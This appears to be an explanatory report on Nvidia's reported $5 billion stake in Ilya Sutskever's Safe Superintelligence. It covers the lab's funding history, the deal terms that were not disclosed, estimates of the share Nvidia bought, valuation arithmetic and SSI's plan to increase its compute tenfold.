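# Nvidia's investment of about $5 billion (nearly 50 billion kronor) in Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence

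## Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia before July 2026

On 27 July 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), an AI lab led by the scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced a long-term partnership in which Nvidia would also invest in the lab. The companies did not disclose the amount, but *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026) cited a person briefed on the deal who put it at $5 billion (nearly 50 billion Swedish kronor). Bloomberg had reported the same figure earlier. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. The deal drew attention because SSI has no product to sell. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) also reported that the company had no revenue and a valuation of $32 billion.

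### Superintelligence, compute and equity

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Researchers usually place it beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person in all areas. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, sees superintelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, according to *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024). The fear is that people could not stop or correct a system smarter than they are if it pursued the wrong goals. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers, or humanity, intend.

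Building an advanced AI system takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. Most current models are neural networks, programs with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by running examples through it and making small changes to those numbers until the output improves. They also need compute to test new research ideas, because a method that works in a small network may fail in a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to try it in a large one.

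The arithmetic in a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that a chip does at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they were originally made for computer graphics, which needs the same kind of parallel arithmetic. Google built a rival chip for AI, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it at first kept for its own use and later rented to other companies through its cloud service. In April 2025 Nvidia's GPUs still held more than 80% of the AI chip market, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

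Nvidia bought an equity stake, meaning part ownership of SSI, so SSI does not have to repay the money as it would a loan. Since SSI has no profits to share out, Nvidia can gain financially from the stake itself only if SSI becomes worth more. The share a given sum buys depends on the valuation, which is what the investor and the company agree the whole business is worth.

### Ilya Sutskever

Sutskever was born in the Soviet Union in 1986, grew up in Israel and studied under Hinton at the University of Toronto. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet, a neural network that labeled photographs far more accurately than earlier programs. It persuaded many researchers that deep neural networks get much better with enough data and GPUs, and the field has largely worked on that basis since. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, counts Sutskever among the first to see that the same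 held for language models.

Google bought Hinton's small company, DNNResearch, in March 2013, and Sutskever went with it to the research group Google Brain. He left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, then a nonprofit, where he became chief scientist. In their joint press release on the 2026 deal, Nvidia (2026) and SSI credit him with contributing to AlphaGo (the program that beat the world's best Go players) and OpenAI's GPT models, and with leading the research that produced "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1. Although the release is promotional, his record is real, and investors in SSI have had to rely on it because the company has had no product.

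OpenAI meanwhile set up a commercial arm to pay for its computers, capping investors' returns and leaving the nonprofit's board in control. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on that board, joined the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo in removing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever had compiled a long dossier that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The board's chair, Greg Brockman, opposed the removal and resigned at once. Within days Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part and joined employees in calling for the board to step down, and Altman was reinstated.

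Accounts of the motive differ in emphasis. Toner later blamed deception by Altman. According to Hetzner, Hinton attributed the split to a disagreement over resources, with Sutskever wanting significant spending on safety and Altman wanting profits. Sutskever made no such complaint in his farewell message in May 2024, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's alignment team with him, also resigned, but he accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20% of its compute.

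### A company with one product

On 19 June 2024, about five weeks after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced SSI. His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They opened offices in Palo Alto, California, and in Tel Aviv, hoping to recruit in both places. Their founding statement described superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product road map." They planned a "straight shot," in which the company would make a safe superintelligence its first product and sell nothing before then.

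The founders said that having no product would protect their work on safety. Hetzner pointed out at the time that they had not explained how they would cover their costs or earn their investors a return, or whether SSI would cap those returns as OpenAI had. A lab with nothing to sell has to rely on its investors for the large amount of money it takes to train large models.

### From $5 billion to $32 billion in seven months

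SSI raised $1 billion in its first funding round on 4 September 2024, eleven weeks after its founding. SSI (2025) lists the investors on its website as the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and SV Angel, plus NFDG, an investment partnership that Gross ran with Nat Friedman. The round valued SSI at $5 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*.

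That Reuters story, of 7 February 2025, was about a second funding round. Four sources said SSI was discussing a valuation of at least $20 billion, four times the September figure. By 18 February the reported valuation was over $30 billion. Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that SSI was raising more than $1 billion and that the San Francisco firm Greenoaks Capital Partners was leading the round with $500 million. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence reportedly valued at $32B* gives the figures reported in April, a $2 billion round at a $32 billion valuation.

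Other accounts of the same round put SSI's valuation at $30 billion. The difference equals the amount raised, so both figures may be right, one before the investment and one after it. Either way, the valuation had risen about sixfold in seven months, while SSI still had no revenue and had published no research.

The investors were paying largely for Sutskever. SSI told even its backers little, according to the Financial Times' sources, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder’s Firm Value Jumps Sixfold After $6 Billion Funding Round*. Three people close to the company would say only that it was working on "unique ways" of building and scaling AI models.

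### Nvidia and Alphabet as earlier investors

Nvidia had probably invested in SSI before its 2026 deal. In April 2025 a source told Reuters that Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had joined the venture firms backing the lab. Some accounts date Alphabet's investment to July 2026, more than a year too late.

The evidence for these stakes is decent but thin. Reuters relied on one person for its report of the investments, could not learn the terms, and got no comment from any of the three companies. The 2026 joint press release names four venture firms among SSI's investors but does not mention Alphabet or an earlier Nvidia stake. However, NeoFeed wrote in July 2026 that Nvidia was already a shareholder and was increasing its investment. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) also lists Nvidia and Alphabet among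 SSI's chief backers. No public source gives the size of either 2025 stake.

Both companies could supply SSI with chips as well as money. Earlier in the same week of April 2025, Google's cloud division had announced a deal to sell SSI access to TPUs, the Google chips on which SSI was then doing most of its research. Reuters described an increasingly common pattern in which large cloud companies invest in AI labs that are also big customers, as Amazon and Google had done with Anthropic and Microsoft had done with OpenAI. Nvidia had by then invested in OpenAI and in Elon Musk's xAI.

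### Meta's approach and the loss of a founder

In the first half of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever turned the offer down. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a timeline of the lab by the forecasting company FutureSearch, dates the reported attempt to June. Meta then hired Gross, one of SSI's three founders, who had been its chief executive, for Meta's new superintelligence lab.

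In a message to staff and investors that SSI published on 3 July 2025, Sutskever wrote that Gross's time at the company had been "winding down" and had ended on 29 June. Sutskever was now formally chief executive and Levy was president, while the technical staff continued to report to Sutskever. Without naming Meta, he wrote that the company had noticed the takeover rumors and was flattered, but meant to see its work through.

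Sutskever also wrote that "we have the compute," so in mid-2025 he was not presenting a shortage of computers as SSI's problem. Thirteen months later SSI announced a plan to have ten times as much computing power. The two statements could both be true, since a lab can have enough computing power to test ideas on a small scale but far too little to train a large model on the ones that work.

### How much money, and how many people

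Reports on the 2026 deal differ on how much SSI had raised, and CTech, an Israeli technology site, published two different totals. *Nvidia makes major investment in Ilya Sutskever’s $32 billion AI startup* gives more than $3 billion before the deal, while *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* gives around $7 billion.

The lower number, $3 billion, is the sum of the $1 billion raised in September 2024 and the $2 billion raised in spring 2025. Sina Finance's *NVIDIA promises to invest $5 billion in a company* (2026) gives the same total. Adding Nvidia's reported $5 billion makes $8 billion, the figure FutureSearch uses.

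The $7 billion figure is harder to explain. SiliconANGLE attributes it to PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies. According to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, PitchBook's $7 billion is what SSI had raised before Nvidia's new money. If 智东西 read the database correctly, the figure cannot be the sum of the $2 billion round and Nvidia's $5 billion, with the first round left out.

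PitchBook's $7 billion figure more likely comes from confused reporting in April 2025. PYMNTS gave the size of that month's round as $6 billion, which adds up to $7 billion with the first $1 billion. The American Bazaar correctly reported the round as $2 billion, but added it to the earlier $1 billion and got "a total of $6 billion" instead of $3 billion. This explanation is a guess. Nobody has published the terms of Alphabet's and Nvidia's 2025 investments, so the two companies may instead have put in money on top of the reported $2 billion, though they would have had to contribute about $4 billion between them to explain the difference.

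The individually reported rounds add up to $3 billion before the deal and $8 billion after it. These totals are uncertain because SSI has confirmed only the first $1 billion, and the rest depends on what unnamed people told reporters. FutureSearch warns that web pages selling company profiles are even less reliable. It says that one total it found, $14.1 billion, was fabricated, and that one automatically generated page credited SSI with $1.2 million in revenue.

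The evidence on SSI's staff numbers supports little more precision than "a few dozen", the phrase used by both CTech and NeoFeed. FutureSearch puts the workforce at roughly 50, but that was also the common figure in July 2025 and may be out of date. 智东西 counted 33 people on LinkedIn who gave SSI as their employer. That count is probably too low, because it misses anyone who does not list the job there, and SSI has reportedly discouraged employees from doing so to make it harder for rivals to poach them.

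For a staff of 50, $8 billion in funding comes to $160 million per employee. The founders had wanted a small team from the beginning, and most of the money was never likely to go to salaries. In a post that Dina quotes, Levy wrote on the day of the announcement that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" ("cracked" is slang for exceptionally skilled) and that the computer "just got bigger."

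## What the two companies announced and what was reported

Nvidia and SSI announced their deal in a short joint press release, and SSI also posted about it on X the same day. The $5 billion figure and the reported speed of the negotiations come from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters. The companies have not disclosed most of the deal's main terms.

### The joint release and SSI's post

In the release, Nvidia and SSI stated that:

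- Nvidia has made a "substantial" investment in SSI.
- SSI gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation of AI computing systems.
- The investment and the access together will let SSI increase its compute by an order of magnitude, or about tenfold.
- The two companies will work together on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms, using SSI's "unique insights into the future of AI."
- Nvidia entered the partnership after getting "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research.

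The only figure in the release is the tenfold increase in SSI's compute. The release does not include a date for the increase or the amount of compute SSI had to begin with. The 12-month deadline comes only from SSI, whose post on X, quoted by Dina, says Nvidia's investment "will let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months." That puts the deadline in late July 2027.

A legal notice at the end of Nvidia's release classes its expectations for the partnership, including the tenfold increase, as forward-looking statements, meaning predictions that may turn out wrong. US securities law gives a company some protection from lawsuits over such predictions if it warns of the risks, and Nvidia listed several, including its dependence on outside manufacturers. The notice is standard and implies no special doubt about SSI. Nobody outside the two companies knows whether they have a contract for the increase.

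The release and the post also differ slightly on where the extra compute comes from. In the release, it depends on both the investment and access to Vera Rubin, but in the post SSI mentioned only the investment. If the extra compute comes mainly from the money, SSI will be buying or renting computers with what Nvidia paid for its shares. If the access matters more, SSI may be getting machines that it could not otherwise have obtained, or not so soon. The companies gave no price for the hardware and did not say whether SSI will own it. 智东西 describes the access as a right to use a large number of Nvidia GPUs, which sounds more like renting, but the wording in the release could also describe a purchase.

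The promise of joint technical work is even vaguer. Nvidia has to design chips years before customers use them, so it would gain from knowing early what kinds of calculation new AI methods will need. SSI could gain from chips that suit its methods. But the companies did not say who will own what they develop together, or what Nvidia may do with what it learns. That could matter a good deal to a lab as secretive as SSI, because Nvidia also sells to SSI's competitors.

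Nvidia saw SSI's research before investing, which is the closest thing in the release to outside evidence that SSI has found something. Few outsiders are known to have seen the work, and Nvidia employs people who can judge it, so its decision to invest is some reason to take the research seriously. It is not a strong reason, because the companies did not say what Nvidia saw, who examined it or whether anyone tried to reproduce a result. Nvidia also earns money when AI labs buy its chips, so it could profit from a partnership with SSI even if the research disappoints, and it had less reason to be strict than a venture capital firm that could profit only from its shares.

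### What Huang, Sutskever and Levy said

In the release, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, mostly praised Sutskever's past work, crediting him with "fundamental breakthroughs at the foundation of modern AI, beginning with AlexNet." He said Nvidia was excited to see what SSI would discover with Vera Rubin. He did not comment on the research Nvidia had been allowed to see.

Sutskever said in the release that SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so. He called the choice of Vera Rubin "our big bet." SSI wrote in its post on X, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Sutskever posted separately, "Time to scale that SSI." Levy made a similar point in his remark about a small team with a big computer.

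The two companies said very little about what the research involves. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, Sutskever described its focus as "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions."

Sutskever and SSI claimed less than some of the coverage suggested. They said that their results so far justify a much larger experiment, not that the method already works at a large scale, which they could hardly know before they have the computer.

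### The $5 billion figure

Bloomberg and then Seetharaman, writing for Reuters, put the investment at $5 billion. The Financial Times gave the same figure, according to 智东西. TechCrunch's own source was less exact, putting the investment at multiple billions, according to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026).

The $5 billion figure is probably right, or close. Several newsrooms reported it, and the vaguer account from TechCrunch's source is compatible with it. But these reports may all rely on the same few people, and neither company confirmed the number in the announcement. Some later pages present the figure as announced rather than reported. Noqta's *NVIDIA Invests $5 Billion in Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence* (2026), for example, wrongly says SSI announced it.

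The conversion to nearly 50 billion kronor assumes a July 2026 exchange rate of a little under 10 kronor to the dollar. It is approximate, because a change of 0.1 kronor in the rate changes the total by half a billion kronor.

Two people told Seetharaman that the deal came together within weeks, which is quick for an investment of this size in a company with no sales to examine. Nvidia may have had a head start if it was already a shareholder, as Reuters had reported. Those weeks may also have covered only the negotiations. Nobody has reported when Nvidia first saw the research or how long it spent reviewing it.

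### What Nvidia disclosed about its Anthropic deal

The companies did not disclose the valuation, the class of shares, any voting rights or board seat, the payment schedule, any duty to buy Nvidia hardware, or any exclusivity terms. Nvidia published more about its late-2025 deal with Anthropic, another AI lab, and that deal gives some idea of what such terms can look like.

In a statement quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia said it was committing to invest "up to $10 billion" in Anthropic, with no stated minimum, while Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn made an initial commitment to use up to one gigawatt of compute capacity on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and AI companies measure the size of computing sites by their electrical power.)

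In its own summary of the deal, Wccftech wrote that Nvidia "will invest $10 billion," leaving out the words "up to." Something similar could have happened with SSI. If its contract has a ceiling of $5 billion, a source could easily have told a reporter that the investment was $5 billion.

### When and how Nvidia pays

SSI would have more freedom if it got all the money at once, but large investments in AI labs sometimes come in parts. Fortune (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with $10 billion paid immediately and the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. SSI has no sales on which to base targets, so any milestones would have to concern research results, the delivery of computers or the release of a product. A product milestone would make it harder for SSI to keep to its straight-shot plan.

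Nvidia "has" made the investment according to the release, "is making" it according to SSI's post, and "will make" it according to the Reuters report. The different tenses could describe three stages of payment, but they could just as well reflect the writers' habits, so the wording does not settle the question.

It is also unclear whether Nvidia is paying entirely in cash. "Equity investment" means that Nvidia receives shares, however it pays for them. A chipmaker could pay partly with computers or with credit for using them. There is no report that Nvidia did so, but such an arrangement would leave SSI less cash for salaries, electricity and other suppliers.

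SSI will probably spend much of the money on Nvidia hardware even if no contract requires it, given Sutskever's "big bet." A contractual requirement would still bind SSI if it later changed its mind, for instance because its methods ran better or more cheaply on Google's TPUs. It would also make it certain that part of Nvidia's investment would return to Nvidia as sales, which is the main worry about circular financing, where a supplier funds its own customer.

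### What Nvidia gets for its money

Without a valuation for the new round, nobody outside the deal can calculate what share of SSI Nvidia bought. The $32 billion valuation in the July coverage dates from the 2025 round.

The class of shares matters most if SSI does badly. Startup investors usually get preferred stock, which typically entitles them to recover their investment before common stockholders get anything. Suppose Nvidia paid $5 billion for 10% of SSI and another company later bought SSI for $10 billion. Nvidia would receive $1 billion if it held common stock, but with typical preferred stock it could take back its $5 billion, leaving far less for the founders and employees. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, so a sale is a realistic possibility.

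Such details can stay secret for years. Fortune noted in June 2026 that Amazon held its stake in Anthropic as preferred stock and convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), and that the conversion terms were still undisclosed. More is known about Google's stake because court documents confirmed that Google held about 14% of Anthropic under a contract that capped its stake at 15%.

A cap like Google's limits how much of a lab one investor can own, but the investor's say in how the lab is run depends on voting rights, board seats and vetoes. A minority investor can, for example, negotiate a veto over any sale of the company, which would let Nvidia stop SSI from selling itself to a rival such as Google. A board seat would give Nvidia a voice in how fast SSI scales up and whether it starts to sell products. SSI's founders expected that having no product would protect its safety work.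 Such rights could weaken that protection, so whether Nvidia has them is probably the most important thing the companies left out.

### Exclusive or priority access

The release does not commit SSI to using only Nvidia's chips. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that the lab had relied mainly on Google's TPUs before the deal, which The Decoder's headline describes as a shift away from them. SSI could make that shift while keeping all its TPUs. If its compute grows tenfold and all of the growth comes from Nvidia, Google's chips will supply at most about a tenth of the total.

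Nvidia asks for exclusivity in some deals. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July 2026, Nvidia described guarantees of up to $105 billion that it gave in August to cover OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data center campus in Ohio. In exchange, the campus will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. That condition applies to one site and a far larger sum, so it is weak evidence about whether the SSI deal includes a similar one.

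Noqta claims that SSI received "priority access" to Vera Rubin, but the companies wrote only "access." SSI's access can't be exclusive, since Anthropic's commitment includes Vera Rubin and OpenAI is deploying the same generation, as Dina noted. Priority would still be worth a lot, because a customer far down the list could have the money and still miss a 12-month deadline. Nvidia wrote in the same quarterly report that it was experiencing "certain supply constraints," and production shipments of Vera Rubin began only in the quarter that started on 27 July, the day of the announcement.

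### No further terms by December 2026

No further terms appear to have become public by early December 2026. Nvidia has published two sets of quarterly figures since the announcement, but the totals give little information about the deal.

The first set ended on 26 July, one day before the announcement. Nvidia then held $99 billion of equity investments and had committed to another $25 billion, of which $18 billion was due by the end of its financial year in January 2027. These commitments, "subject to certain contingencies," were to AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies. Nvidia did not break the total down by company. The $5 billion could be part of that $25 billion only if Nvidia had signed with SSI by 26 July and had not yet paid.

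Nvidia's investments in other companies were worth $109.7 billion by 25 October, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). If the two totals cover the same holdings, their value rose by almost $11 billion in a quarter, which is enough to include a $5 billion payment to SSI. The rise does not prove that Nvidia made the payment, because the total also changes with share prices and Nvidia's other purchases. Osmonbekov's *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (2026) gives a figure for spending alone, but that figure also combines many companies.

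Nvidia may never have to disclose more about the deal. US rules generally require a company to disclose only what would matter to its investors, and $5 billion is about eight days' profit for Nvidia, whose net income in the quarter to July was $59.7 billion. SSI is privately owned and does not have to publish accounts. If the remaining terms do become public, it may be through a court case, as happened with Google's.

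## SSI's valuation and the share $5 billion could buy

SSI's last reported valuation was $32 billion, in spring 2025. Nvidia and SSI did not publish a new one with their deal, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026. FutureSearch updated its page on the lab in the autumn and still listed the April 2025 round as the last with a known valuation.

Without a current valuation, the $5 billion could have bought anything from about a twentieth to about a sixth of the company.

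### Pre-money and post-money

A pre-money valuation leaves out the new investment, and a post-money valuation includes it. The new investor's share is

share = investment / (pre-money valuation + investment)

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, shows how one funding round can produce two valuations. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the company at $10 billion before an investment of nearly $2 billion. *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026) gives $12 billion, which includes the new money. The investors got about 16.7% of the company ($2 billion of $12 billion), not the 20% obtained by dividing by $10 billion.

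For Nvidia's reported $5 billion in SSI, three cases cover most of the plausible range:

- At $32 billion pre-money, Nvidia gets 5/37, or 13.5%.
- At $32 billion post-money, it gets 5/32, or 15.6%.
- At $100 billion pre-money, it gets 5/105, or 4.8%.

The 15.6% case is the least likely. The $32 billion was probably already a post-money figure in 2025, as the $30 billion in other accounts suggests. If it were also the post-money figure in 2026, SSI would have been worth only $27 billion before Nvidia's money arrived, about 16% less than a year earlier. That is possible, but companies rarely accept a lower valuation just as they announce that their research is ready to scale. Nvidia would get 13.5% if SSI's share price had not changed since spring 2025.

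There are two rough ways to guess how far SSI's valuation moved. The first is to compare it with Thinking Machines, which went from $12 billion after its 2025 round to a proposed $40 billion before its next one. The same 3.3-fold rise would put SSI at about $107 billion before Nvidia's investment and give Nvidia 4.5%. The second is to assume that SSI's owners sold the same fraction of the company as in 2025, when they sold about 6% for $2 billion. At that fraction, $5 billion implies a post-money valuation of $80 billion. Both guesses suggest a stake nearer to 5% than to 15%. Nvidia could have bargained for more, because it was also offering access to hardware that SSI wanted.

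These percentages leave out any shares Nvidia already held. If Nvidia had invested $500 million in SSI's 2025 round, as much as the lead investor, Greenoaks, it would have owned about 1.6% of SSI. The new shares would have diluted that stake to about 1.4%, and Nvidia's total in the first case would be 14.9% instead of 13.5%. The unknown valuation affects the total much more.

The formula also assumes that SSI issued new shares for the whole sum. That is a safe assumption if the money is paying for SSI's computers, since buying shares from earlier investors would have given SSI no money.

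### How investors price a company without revenue

Investors usually value a company by forecasting its profits, or by looking at what similar companies cost per dollar of sales. Neither method works for SSI, which has no sales and hasn't said when it will. Investors can instead ask what the company would be worth if its plan worked, how long that would take and how likely the plan is to work.

They also have to discount future money, because it is worth less than money now. At 10% a year, $1 invested today grows to $2.14 in eight years, so $2.14 received then is worth $1 today.

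Suppose, purely as an illustration, that success would make SSI worth $3 trillion in eight years and that failure would leave it worth nothing. Discounted at 10% a year, $3 trillion is worth about $1.4 trillion today. At a price of $32 billion for the whole company, an investor breaks even if the chance of success is 32/1,400, or about 2.3%. In general,

chance needed = price today × (1 + discount rate)^years / value if successful

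OpenAI was worth $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. A successful SSI would have to be worth 2.4 times that. The eight years are also a guess. FutureSearch expects SSI to have a model as good as the best around April 2031, which would leave about three years to turn it into a $3 trillion business.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

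| Assumption changed | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3% |
| Success is worth $1.25 trillion | 5.5% |
| Success is worth $10 trillion | 0.7% |
| Success takes 5 years | 1.7% |
| Success takes 15 years | 4.5% |
| Discount rate of 5% | 1.6% |
| Discount rate of 20% | 4.6% |
| Price today of $100 billion | 7.1% |
| Later share sales halve today's owners' portion | 4.6% |

The last row accounts for dilution. If SSI needs tens of billions of dollars more before it succeeds, it will probably sell more shares to raise the money, and today's shareholders will own a smaller part of the $3 trillion. An investor that values success at $1.25 trillion, discounts at 20% and expects its stake to be halved needs SSI to have about a 22% chance of success.

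Assuming that failure leaves nothing is a little too harsh, since another company might still buy SSI for its staff or computers. If a failed SSI were worth the equivalent of $5 billion today, the chance of success needed in the original example would fall to 1.9%.

The 2.3% shows that an investor can invest at a $32 billion valuation while expecting SSI to fail. It is not an estimate of SSI's chances, and it doesn't show that the valuation was cheap. People who find the price absurd may disagree with the investors less about SSI than about how much superintelligence would be worth to the company that built it and how much of that value the company could keep.

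### Other young labs with well-known founders

Thinking Machines is the closest comparison to SSI in price, but it has released much more. It sells Tinker, a tool for adapting AI models to a customer's own data, and Ghaffary names the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates as a customer. In July 2026 it released its first model, Inkling, which anyone can download. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The company acknowledged that Inkling was not the strongest model available.

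A second-generation model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. 孙 (2026) reports in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* that it scored 31 on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where the best downloadable model scored 46. Investors can look up how far Thinking Machines is behind, but they can't do the same for SSI.

Thinking Machines was still negotiating its $40 billion valuation on 6 November 2026, when 孙 cited a Business Insider report of a $5 billion round. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* had put the round at $1 billion or more in September, and soon afterwards Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported $5 billion to $6 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*, the company had also discussed a valuation of up to $60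 billion in late 2025 without completing a deal. If the round closes at $5 billion and $40 billion pre-money, the new investors will get 11.1% of a company with a product and customers. At $32 billion pre-money, the same sum would have bought Nvidia only slightly more of SSI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reported in March that AMI had raised $1.03 billion at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, when it was less than three months old. AMI had no product then and expected its research to take years, according to the technology site VKTR. It promised to publish its findings and release much of its code.

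AMI's round looks a lot like SSI's first one. Both labs raised $1 billion, SSI at a valuation of $5 billion and AMI at a post-money valuation of about $4.5 billion. Investors therefore seem to value a new lab with a very famous scientist and no results at roughly $5 billion. SSI stands out because its valuation then jumped to $32 billion, again with no results that outsiders could see.

Investors have since raised their prices for less famous founders too. Flapping Airplanes, a lab that wants to train AI with less data and compute, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes a company with no product or customers, whose investors are paying for ideas instead of income. SSI's lack of a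 product was thus no longer unusual by late 2026, although its old valuation was still more than five times Flapping Airplanes' valuation.

FutureSearch calls these companies "neolabs", meaning billion-dollar startups founded by researchers who left the big labs. It rates SSI as the most likely of them to challenge the leading labs, but expects it to reveal the least to the public.

### Doubts about the price

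Dina's report on the SSI deal was headlined "Nvidia just invested in a company that sells nothing." The news site Semafor accepted that SSI might have something but advised skepticism, because "AI breakthroughs don't usually happen in secret." That argument was stronger when most labs published their work. OpenAI developed o1, the reasoning model credited to Sutskever, largely in secret, but then released it, and people could test it. While SSI keeps its work secret, outsiders can't tell whether its idea is good or has failed.

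The case for paying anyway rests mainly on Sutskever. Reuters wrote in 2025 of his "stellar track record in predicting the next big thing in AI development," and Huang pointed to AlexNet when he explained Nvidia's investment. That record is a good argument if SSI needs only a 2% or even a 7% chance of success, because few people have been right about the direction of AI as early or as often. If the chance has to be 22%, the argument is much weaker, since Sutskever did his best-known work with strong colleagues and, at Google and OpenAI, with a large company's computers or money behind him. SSI also has to catch up with labs far ahead of it in products and revenue.

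Supporters can also point to the "rare access" to SSI's research that Nvidia had before it invested. This access can't explain the $32 billion valuation, which investors agreed to more than a year earlier. It could justify a higher valuation in 2026, but the companies did not disclose one, so outsiders can't use it to gauge how impressed Nvidia was.

Even then it would have been a poor measure, because Nvidia also profits from selling chips to SSI. Semafor suggests that Nvidia was in effect paying for a customer, and adds that if SSI fails, someone else will want its computers, just as others leased spare capacity from SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Meta. This reasonably explains why Nvidia would take the risk, but it does little to support a valuation of $32 billion or more. Computers bought with $5 billion would cover only a small part of that, and they lose value as newer chips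 arrive. If SSI is renting them, it will have no computers to sell.

### FutureSearch's forecast for the end of 2027

FutureSearch's median forecast for SSI's reported valuation at the end of 2027 is $32 billion, the same as the old figure. FutureSearch gives about a 10% chance that the valuation will be below $31 billion and a 10% chance that it will be above $110 billion.

FutureSearch is forecasting SSI's most recently reported valuation, whatever the company is worth by then. If no new figure is reported, the answer stays at $32 billion, so a median of $32 billion doesn't mean that FutureSearch expects SSI's value to stay flat for almost three years. FutureSearch puts about half of the probability on exactly $32 billion, because SSI has already taken $5 billion from Nvidia without disclosing a valuation. It puts another 10% below $31 billion, which leaves at most about 40% for anything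 above $32 billion. It expects any new figure to be much larger than the old one.

A 50% chance that the valuation stays undisclosed may be too high. The press reported the valuations from SSI's first two rounds, which many people knew because several venture firms took part. Nvidia is the only investor named in the 2026 deal. If SSI raises money from a larger group before the end of 2027, its valuation will probably leak again.

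A newly published valuation would also tend to overstate SSI's worth, because companies and their investors are more likely to publicize a rise than a fall. The silence since July therefore hints that Nvidia's price was not very high, but the evidence is weak because SSI keeps quiet about nearly everything.

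## How SSI could increase its compute tenfold

SSI promised a tenfold increase without disclosing its starting point, and ten times a very small cluster could still be a small cluster.

It also didn't give a unit, so SSI could be counting chips, electrical power or operations per second. The choice matters because newer chips each do more work. Suppose SSI had been using 10,000 of Google's Ironwood chips, a TPU generation introduced in April 2025. Each has a peak speed of 4,614 teraflops, or trillion operations per second (Data Center Dynamics, 2025). A Rubin GPU from Nvidia reaches about 17,500 teraflops at the same 8-bit precision. SSI could then reach ten times its old speed by adding about 24,000 Rubin GPUs, which would give it only 3.4 times as many chips. At 16-bit precision, where Rubin's lead is smaller, it would need to add about 52,000.

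The new chips would also be more useful for large training runs if they formed one computer. Such a run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which is difficult across small clusters in several data centers. Sutskever spoke of "a big NVIDIA computer," which suggests a single large cluster, but neither company named a site.

### What SSI had before the deal

Google Cloud announced its April 2025 TPU deal with SSI in one sentence in a long list of customers. Darren Mowry, who manages Google's partnerships with startups, told Reuters that the deal covered "significant quantities" of chips. A TechCrunch source, cited by Data Center Dynamics, said Google Cloud was SSI's primary computing provider. SSI may also have had some Nvidia GPUs by then, since Reuters' sources said it was "primarily" using TPUs, and Google rents out both.

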